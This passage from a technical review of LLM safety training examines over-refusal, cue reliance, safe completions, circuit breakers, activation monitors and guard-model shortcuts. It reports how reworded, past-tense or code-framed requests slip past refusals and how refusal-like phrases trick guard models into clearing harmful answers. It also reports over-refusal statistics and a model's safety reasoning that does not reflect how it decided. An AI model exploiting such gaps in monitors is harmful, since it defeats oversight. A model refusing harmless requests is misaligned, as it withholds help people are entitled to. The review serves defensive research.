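The harmless requests account for the whole fall in over-refusal. But used alone, they more than doubled compliance with harmful requests without the template. The model apparently relied more on the format once alarming words stopped being a reliable guide. Liu and colleagues saw the same shift early in training with the full method, before the template step began. Making a model rely less on one cue can therefore make it rely more on another, and developers can correct only for cues that someone has thought of.

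Adding harmless requests reduced over-refusal more than carefully choosing the words to build them around. In supervised training without the template step, over-refusal was 48.7% with no harmless requests, 35.3% with requests built around randomly chosen words and 28.0% with requests built around high-scoring ones. Random choice therefore gave about two thirds of the reduction, but harmful compliance was higher (19.8% instead of 14.1%). Words chosen at random from a harmful request will often include the alarming ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate their effect. A better control would add the same number of harmless requests containing none of those words.

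On the 150 matched pairs described earlier, refusals of the harmless versions fell from 94.7% to 32.7%, while the rate of safe responses to the harmful versions barely changed (98.7% to 98.0%). The model became much better at telling apart harmful and harmless requests that share sensitive words. However, the same procedure was used to generate the harmless requests for training and for this test, so the model may have learned to recognise their style.

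### Training on reasons without the refusal sentence

Kim and Kim changed the responses in the training data and kept the requests the same. They split each refusal in their 256 safety examples into a stock sentence (such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help) and the reason for refusing. They then trained four base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on the stock sentence alone, the reason alone, or both. The table shows over-refusal on XSTest, then on OKTest.

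| Model | Sentence and reason | Sentence only | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% / 59% | 52% / 56% | 29% / 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% / 45% | 44% / 47% | 25% / 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% / 49% | 50% / 44% | 32% / 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% / 45% | 69% / 49% | 35% / 24% |

Models trained on reasons alone refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained on both parts. They complied with at most 6% of the requests in each of two sets of direct harmful requests, compared with at most 3% for the models trained on both. When GPT-5.1 was the judge, the compliance rates differed by at most 3 percentage points, and neither kind of training had consistently lower rates.

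Cutting each reason to one sentence preserved most of the benefit, so the length of the responses doesn't explain the result. The pattern also held in models with up to 72 billion parameters and with 2,048 safety examples. Reasons that named the requested act worked better than generic ones. In Llama, over-refusal on XSTest was 20% with specific reasons and 34% with generic ones.

### Why a stock sentence invites a shortcut

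A stock refusal is the same for every harmful request, so to predict it the model needs only one bit of information about the request, which is whether it belongs with the harmful examples. Any cue that separates harmful examples from harmless ones can supply that bit. After the first word or two, the rest of the sentence follows almost automatically. If refusals instead gave 256 different reasons, telling them apart would take up to 8 bits, which the model could get only from the content of the request. The loss would then stay high for longer if the model ignored that content.

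Including a reason in the refusal doesn't guarantee that the model learns to recognize intent, since it could predict a sentence about counterfeiting being illegal from the word "counterfeit" alone. But a reason also lets the response begin with the subject of the request, whereas an opening apology commits the model to refusing at once. Moving the apology to the end of the response cut Llama's over-refusal on XSTest from 61% to 40%, which supports the idea that this early commitment matters.

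Kim and Kim's other experiments suggest that using the same wording every time is more of a problem than the apology itself. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, over-refusal rose from 29% to 56%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. When they used 15 differently worded refusal sentences instead of one, over-refusal was 45%.

They also tested whether training can make a model associate a refusal sentence with a particular word. They trained five versions of the model, one for each of five words, including "steal" and "shoot". In each version's training data, the refusal sentence followed only requests containing that version's word, and reasons alone followed the rest. Refusals of harmless requests containing the word rose by 6 to 24 points. The largest rise, for "money", is misleading because refusals of those requests also rose by 18 points in the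 other four versions. The smallest rise amounts to three of the 50 test requests for that word. Still, refusals rose for all five words, as expected if the training data had turned them into cues.

Gradient starvation can't fully explain the effect of stock sentences, because Kim and Kim found a similar effect without any training. They put two safety examples in the prompt of an untuned model. Llama's over-refusal on XSTest was 48% when the examples contained both stock sentences and reasons, and 19% when they contained only reasons. The model may have been continuing a conspicuous pattern in the prompt.

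Training on reasons alone barely improved the models' refusal of disguised harmful requests, which suggests that it didn't teach them to judge intent. Averaged over four benchmarks that include such requests, Llama's harmful compliance rate was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with both parts, and Mistral's was 15% and 16%. The change halved Llama's over-refusal on XSTest but barely changed how often it failed to refuse. It seems to have made the models less likely to refuse because of a cue, but not much better at recognising harm when cues are missing.

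### Does reasoning about a written policy help?

Another option is to teach models a written policy directly and train them to reason about it, as OpenAI did for o1 and o3. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that models trained on labelled examples have to infer the rules from the labels, which leads to poor decision boundaries.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without safety data. It puts the relevant policy text in the system prompt, has a model reason about each request and answer it, and filters the results with a second model that is also given the policy. It then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the filtered examples, so the trained model has to recall the policy by itself. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, again with a scoring model that is given the policy.

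OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering the harmless requests in XSTest. A remedy for cue reliance should improve both. But these finished models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the policy training contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed the disguises against models that don't reason this way.

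Later tests of open models are less encouraging. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and it did not reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of the models. When the written reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring an answer, 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the outcome.

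A model could judge intent while reading the prompt, so an early decision isn't necessarily based on cues. Still, the results suggest that a model's written reasoning about safety is weak evidence of how it decided.

Ri and colleagues also trained the four models on STAR-1, a public set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning about a safety policy. They conclude that methods like this mostly trade harmful compliance for over-refusal. One can check this by treating refusal as a threshold on a normally distributed score, as in the invented translation example. The distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests is then

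d = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless refused)

The value of d rises when a model gets better at telling the requests apart, but stays the same when the model only becomes more cautious. The last column is calculated from the reported rates, and each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% | 0.43 → 0.34 |
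| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% | 0.26 → 0.28 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 0.76 → 0.47 |

The STAR-1 results support the conclusion well. Three models became more cautious and one became less cautious, but there was little sign that any of them got much better at separating harmful from harmless requests. The benchmarks are deliberately hard, which keeps d low throughout. Another method, RAPO, trains a model to match the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request. Its results fit the conclusion less well. It raised d to 0.78 in Qwen and 0.93 in Olmo, but it made the other two models refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

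STAR-1 looks better in Liu and colleagues' comparison on the 7B model. Over-refusal was 35.0% after STAR-1 training and 48.7% after their ordinary supervised training, with harmful compliance between 9% and 10% after both. DeShortcut-Align's supervised version did only slightly better on over-refusal, at 33.7%. But removing the template raised the STAR-1 model's harmful compliance by 15 points, so training it to reason about a policy had not ended its reliance on that cue.

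The policy text may not be what matters either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety.

Training on policy reasoning can also leave older behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on policy-based reasoning from seven stronger ones. The trained models learned the reasoning pattern but still gave unsafe answers, often to requests they answered safely on most other attempts. Their unsafe answers had internal representations closer to those of the original model. Picking whichever of eight answers was least similar to the original model in this respect cut harmful compliance by about 28% to 35% in relative terms, and a similar benefit remained after reinforcement training. This suggests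 that the training added a safer way of responding without fully replacing the old one.

### Tests on wording absent from training

A fall in over-refusal is some evidence that a model has learned something better than cues. Refusing harmful requests in forms that training did not include would be stronger evidence.

Liu and colleagues partly tested this. They used two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request, and one that adds computer-optimised characters. Across the three methods, average harmful compliance fell from 17.3% to 8.3% with supervised training and from 7.3% to 2.3% with reinforcement training. These results don't justify their conclusion that the model evaluates intent and has not switched to other shortcuts, because each test used only 100 of AdvBench's blatant requests, and the reinforcement data drew on collections that already contain disguised requests.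 They also did not test translation, encoding or changes of tense.

Kim and Kim's tests of disguised requests showed no clear gain over training on full refusals. OpenAI claims that deliberative alignment generalises strongly to unfamiliar situations, and shows o1 decoding and refusing a request written in a simple cipher. One example can't establish a rate, and the past-tense results suggest weaker generalisation. OpenAI says it used the method on its o-series models, yet o1-preview, an early o-series model, answered most harmful requests when they were put in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their own fix only on past-tense requests, the form they had trained on.

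Work on other languages also suggests that the training data need to cover the form a request takes. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, whereas multilingual data helped. In BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a small experiment with a 1.5B model, STAR-1 training carried over to other languages better when the reasoning was translated along with the requests. However, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* found that training on a stronger model's refusals raised harmful compliance by up to 16.6 points, and that removing refusals of borderline requests reduced or reversed the increase.

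### Would the improvements survive further training?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kim and Kim fine-tuned their improved models on harmless data afterwards, and OpenAI reports no such test in its announcement. There is little reason to assume the improvements would last, because none of these methods is designed to stop harmless fine-tuning from lowering a model's general tendency to refuse.

Removing the stock sentence could make a model's safety more or less likely to survive fine-tuning. If fine-tuning weakens safety by replacing an opening apology with the start of an answer, a model that never needed the apology might keep more of its safety. But such a model starts its refusals more like ordinary answers, which might make it easier for fine-tuning to turn refusals into answers. Fine-tuning Kim and Kim's three versions of the same model on the same harmless data would show which effect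 is larger.

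## Can refusal be tied to the harm of the answer instead of the wording of the request?

Developers can tie refusal more closely to the harm of an answer, and methods that do this have reduced harmful answers to many kinds of reworded requests. But whatever these methods use to identify harm can also learn to rely on surface cues.

A system that judged only the answer A would satisfy

P(block | request, A) = P(block | A)

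If refusal depended only on the harm of the answer, wording could affect the outcome only by changing the answer. The system would block two differently worded requests if both led to the same working instructions for causing harm. But it would also give general background to someone who had just announced a plan to hurt somebody, because the background alone is harmless. Practical methods therefore also use the request, or use the model's activations instead of the finished text.

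### Safe completions

OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-5 in August 2025 with a method it calls safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues explain that the method builds on deliberative alignment, the policy-based training used for o1 and o3, but drops the binary choice between complying and refusing.

The supervised stage changes in only one respect. The model that writes the training examples now chooses whether to answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives.

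The reinforcement stage changes more. Two scoring models rate each response between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is the product:

r = h · s

A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets an intermediate score. Helpfulness can be direct, which means doing what the user asked, or indirect, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative. The table shows invented scores for four responses to a request with both legitimate and harmful uses. The last column shows what a simple average would give.

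| Response | h | s | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Multiplying the scores gives full instructions a reward of zero, whereas averaging them would give full instructions almost as high a reward as a bare refusal. With multiplication, the safe overview gets the highest reward. If training rewarded only refusal, the bare refusal would get the highest reward instead.

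However, the product doesn't rule out every violation. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.9 would get a reward of 0.9, which is higher than the safe overview's. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible within the policy, but this reward can be higher for a response with a minor violation if that response is helpful enough.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which had depended on whether a prompt sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. The new policy depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work. Stated intent still counts, and both scoring models receive the prompt, so its wording can still influence the reward.

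### Comparing GPT-5 with o3

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

GPT-5's share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, with a smaller gain on benign prompts. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. The method should help most on dual-use prompts because their intent is unclear. The safe-completion model did slightly worse than the comparison model on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra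 failures were probably minor, the kind the product reward allows.

On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, the controlled model gained more than a full point on malicious prompts. But a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives scores up to 3, so a model can gain two points without giving the user what they asked for.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less dangerous than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

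The automatic safety grader applied OpenAI's policy, and training had also rewarded responses that followed that policy, so human ratings are a useful check. Reviewers who had not seen the policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They could rate two responses as equally helpful, so the last two columns don't add up to 100%.

| Comparison | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, safe completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completions |
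|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The safety gains are modest, but they came with a large gain in helpfulness, so GPT-5 did not become safer merely by refusing more.

None of this directly measures how much wording still matters. The closest evidence is the pair of pyrotechnics prompts described at the start. For the engineering-style version, o3 supplied technical figures, while GPT-5 withheld them and offered safety standards and a circuit template without numbers. That is only one prompt, and Yuan and colleagues don't show GPT-5's answer to the blunter version. A proper test would take many requests, word each in several ways without changing the information sought, and compare how harmful the answers are.

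Said and Sani's study of tense comes close to this test for a later model. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers more than twice as often to past-tense requests as to present-tense ones. The study counted harmful answers, not refusals, so the gap can't be explained by the model refusing present-tense requests and safely answering past-tense ones. If OpenAI kept safe-completion training for GPT-5.1, that training did not stop the harm of the model's answers from depending on wording.

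### Interrupting a harmful answer

An older method acts on a model's activations while the model writes its answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that the activations that normally produce harmful text no longer do. They argued that harmful content stays much the same however someone obtains it, so a defence aimed at the answer doesn't need to anticipate every way of asking.

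The training uses one loss for harmful text and another for ordinary text:

L(harmful) = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

L(ordinary) = ‖h_old − h_new‖

Here h_old is the original model's activations on a piece of text, and h_new is those of the model in training. The first loss reaches zero when h_old and h_new are at right angles, so that the new model no longer processes harmful text as the old one did. It may then produce incoherent text instead of a polite refusal. The second loss keeps the model's processing of other text the same. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

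Llama 3 already refused most direct harmful requests, which made it hard to produce the harmful activations the method needs. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from the training examples and kept the harmful answers. With no request in the example, the model can't learn to respond to the request's wording.

The table shows harmful-compliance rates before and after training, with over-refusal on ordinary chats in the last row.

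| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| Requests reworded by a language model | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Requests in other languages | 34.1% → 7.3% | 19.3% → 3.5% |
| Replies with a harmful opening already supplied | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Over-refusal | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

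Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. Over-refusal in Llama nearly tripled, though from a low level. XSTest was in the training data, so it was not an independent check.

The method cut compliance by about 95% when a harmful answer had already begun, but by only 60% to 66% for the reworded requests in the table. Perhaps the answers to those requests looked less like the harmful answers in the training data. Zou and colleagues also trained models on one category of harm at a time and found that protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training data. Tying refusal to the answer instead of the request therefore still leaves the problem of generalising beyond the training data.

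Later results are mixed. Chua and colleagues retrained the method on two newer models and tested them on four kinds of disguised request. They measured harmfulness as an average score between 0 and 1, not as a compliance rate. The score fell from 0.43 to 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.51 in Qwen2.5-7B, even after longer training and a search for better settings. They were promoting a rival method, though they appear to have seriously tried to make this one work.

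### Strengthening the link between harm and refusal

The rival method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), trains a model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals rise together. Chua and colleagues, who published it in July 2026, based it on their finding that disguised requests often leave one of these signals high and the other low.

Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the model's activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_refuse the equivalent for refusal at the end of the prompt. The loss for each request is

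harmful: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refuse)

harmless: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse)

If a harmful request has a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. A similar loss covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, which gives the model a second chance to detect harm it missed in the request. Another term trains the model to write refusals, and a final one penalises changes to its answers to harmless requests.

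The formula rewards high values of both signals but does not make one depend on the other. Chua and colleagues say the two become coupled indirectly during training. After training, the two directions were more alike in the layers involved, and requests that were set inside a persona or reworded scored high on both.

The table shows average harmfulness scores for disguised requests, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

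| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.43 / 10.9% | 0.63 / 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.16 / 23.9% | 0.26 / 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.12 / 11.3% | 0.51 / 5.7% |
| HARC | 0.09 / 3.5% | 0.13 / 2.6% |

HARC made both models safer and less prone to over-refusal, while few of the training-data changes in the previous section did both. Part of the improvement came from the coupling losses. Without them, training Llama on only the other two loss terms gave a harmfulness score of 0.23 on three of the four tests, compared with 0.12 for the full method, and an over-refusal rate of 6.5% instead of 3.5%.

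Over-refusal fell in the smaller models but rose in the larger ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.06, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-72B, over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on a second test of harmless requests. This may be because HARC takes its directions from AdvBench's blatant requests and a collection of ordinary chats, which differ in wording as well as harm. If the harmfulness direction partly represents alarming words, HARC ties refusal more tightly to those words too. The fall in the smaller models suggests that this wasn't the main effect there.

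Requests presented as computer code remained a problem. Llama's score on these fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, while its scores on the other three kinds fell to 0.06 or less. Both signals are weak for requests presented as code, so the coupling loss has little to strengthen. HARC can only make a model act on harm that the model already represents.

### Reading the harmfulness signal directly

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add a monitor that reads its activations. Latent Guard, built by Zhao and colleagues, compares the activations at the end of the user's instruction with those for known harmful and harmless requests. If they are closer to the harmful group, the system can cut off the model's response. The guard's classification doesn't depend on whether the model is about to refuse, so it can catch harmful requests that the model would answer and clear harmless ones that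 the model would refuse.

Latent Guard performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters. It flagged 75% of the persuasive rewordings that had got past Qwen2's refusals, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. Latent Guard also needs far fewer computing resources to run. *HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) puts the memory needed for a separate guard with 7 billion parameters at about 14 gigabytes, whereas a monitor of this type reuses activations that the chat model already computes.

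Others have found the signal less reliable. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, rebuilt Latent Guard for Llama-3.1-8B using one set of harmful requests and Alpaca's harmless ones. The rebuilt version missed many of the harmful requests in two other collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which is surprising because AdvBench's requests are blatant. The choice of reference examples may explain the misses, since Zhao and colleagues had themselves noticed that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do.

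*ALTSTEER* instead monitors the refusal signal. When the signal is positive, it steers the model first towards a refusal and then towards a safe alternative. Its signal separated harmful from harmless requests more consistently across data sets. But it can only act on requests that already move the model towards refusing, so it could miss a harmful request inside a persona, which leaves the refusal signal low in Llama.

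False alarms are the other risk. In probe experiments by Wang and colleagues, classifiers trained on activations flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions. Those classifiers used a different method and read a different token than Latent Guard does, so the figures don't apply directly to it. But they do show that a classifier can still learn trigger words when it has access to a model's activations.

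Monitors can also check the answer. Zou and colleagues trained classifiers on the same data as their circuit breakers, ran them on the model's activations at every token it wrote, and stopped the answer as soon as a token was flagged. Llama 3's average rate of harmful compliance across five tests fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the simplest classifier and to 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that over-refusal matched the circuit breakers' rate of 6.2%. None of the attacks were designed to evade the classifiers, so the results are probably optimistic.

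### Can the judge learn a shortcut too?

Guard models learn from labelled examples, as chat models do, and they also learn shortcuts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, report that guards often rely heavily on keywords associated with a label in their training data, and that their accuracy drops significantly when the distribution of keywords changes. Reducing this reliance was not enough to make the guards robust, because they also had to learn features that do indicate harm.

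Wording can also mislead guards that judge answers instead of prompts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that refusal-like phrases in an answer strongly bias guards toward classifying the whole answer as safe.

The cause appears to be how developers collect training data. They often take safe answers from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful answers from models that don't, so refusals and harmful content almost never occur together. In WildGuardMix, a widely used data set, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labelled safe. In a second data set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard could therefore classify half of WildGuardMix's responses to harmful prompts correctly by recognising refusal phrases.

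Feng and colleagues added a refusal-like sentence to harmful answers and changed nothing else. The table shows the share of harmful answers for which at least one of three such sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to safe. For comparison, the last column gives the effect of three sentences that contain no refusal.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal-like sentence | Control sentence |
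|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages understate the effect on WildGuard, which detected only 67% of the harmful answers to begin with. The added sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public, were less affected, at about 6% each. Smaller versions generally did worse.

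Some guards label refusals separately. When Qwen3Guard 8B changed its verdict on an altered answer to safe, it relabelled the answer as a refusal only 19% of the time. In most of these cases it still classified the answer as complying with a harmful request, so misclassifying answers as refusals does not fully explain the guards' changed verdicts.

The differences between data sets fit the shortcut explanation. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe answers, many of which explain risks or redirect the user instead of just refusing. A guard trained on it can't rely on the absence of a refusal phrase to identify harmful answers, so it has to learn something else about the content. But guards trained on Aegis2 differ from the others in more than their training data, and nobody has trained the same guard on both kinds of data.

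To remove the shortcut, Feng and colleagues looked for the components of each guard that produce it and switched them off. They froze the guard's weights and learned an on-off setting for every attention head and neuron. They trained these settings so that the components left on would reproduce the guard's normal verdicts and those switched off would reproduce its mistaken ones. A penalty kept the switched-off group small, at 0.7% to 8.6% of all components.

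The repair cut the average share of changed verdicts across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% on one test set and from 20.4% to 4.1% on another. Overall accuracy at identifying harmful answers hardly changed on the first set and improved slightly on the second, and the guards still recognised 97% of genuine refusals, down from 99%. The repair also worked when the sentences appeared elsewhere in the answer. However, these tests used the same three sentences as the repair, so they are weak evidence about other phrases and no evidence about other cues.

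This shortcut matters especially for safe completions, which often refuse one part of a request and help with another. A judge that treats the refusal as proof of safety could miss harmful detail in the rest. If such a judge supplied the safety score in reinforcement learning, the model could earn a high reward by adding apologies to harmful detail. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-5. OpenAI's judge is a reasoning model that reads the policy, and Feng and colleagues did not test it. Reasoning isn't a complete safeguard, though, because GuardReasoner also reasons before giving its verdict. The human ratings are therefore some of the most valuable evidence that safe-completion training works.

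### Do these methods survive harmless fine-tuning?

No one seems to have directly tested whether safe-completion training, circuit breakers or HARC still work after harmless fine-tuning. All three store their protection in the model's weights, which later training can change, so they have no more obvious defence against such fine-tuning than the changes to training data do.

The nearest evidence comes from harmful fine-tuning, which is a harsher test. Chua and colleagues trained protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples and measured how quickly the protection disappeared. HARC's protection lasted for about 160 examples, roughly as long as that of ordinary refusal training, while circuit breakers kept some effect up to about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's weakness to how little it changes the model's activations, which leaves an attacker less to undo. They give the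 same reason for why HARC reduces ability and increases over-refusal only slightly.

A monitor that reads activations is more promising, because the signal that Latent Guard uses largely survived when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including some that had never had safety training and some whose refusal behavior had been deliberately removed. Such signals don't seem to depend on refusal training, although they may still partly reflect wording.

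*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that harmfulness remained easy to detect in coding models that had begun to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. But it trained a new probe for each version of a model. A monitor that uses a probe fitted before fine-tuning might do worse, because the signal can move to a different place in the model's activations.

In the invented translation example, suppose harmful requests originally score 3.0 on average and harmless ones 0, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1.8. If the old probe registers only 60% of that difference after fine-tuning, the harmful average falls to 1.8. The probe then catches 50% of harmful requests instead of 88%, even though a new probe might work as well as the old one originally did. Harmless fine-tuning may do less damage, since harmfulness scores barely moved in the *DataShield* experiments. A careful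 developer would still refit the probe after each round of training and test it on requests that sound alike but differ in harm.

A separate guard model avoids this problem because fine-tuning the chat model doesn't change the guard's weights. The guard can still become less accurate if the chat model starts writing unfamiliar kinds of answers, as when Llama Guard labelled single-letter replies unsafe. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can keep a guard in place, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without one. A company could also run Latent Guard on an unmodified copy of the original model, which would keep the signal fixed but lose much of the saving in computation.
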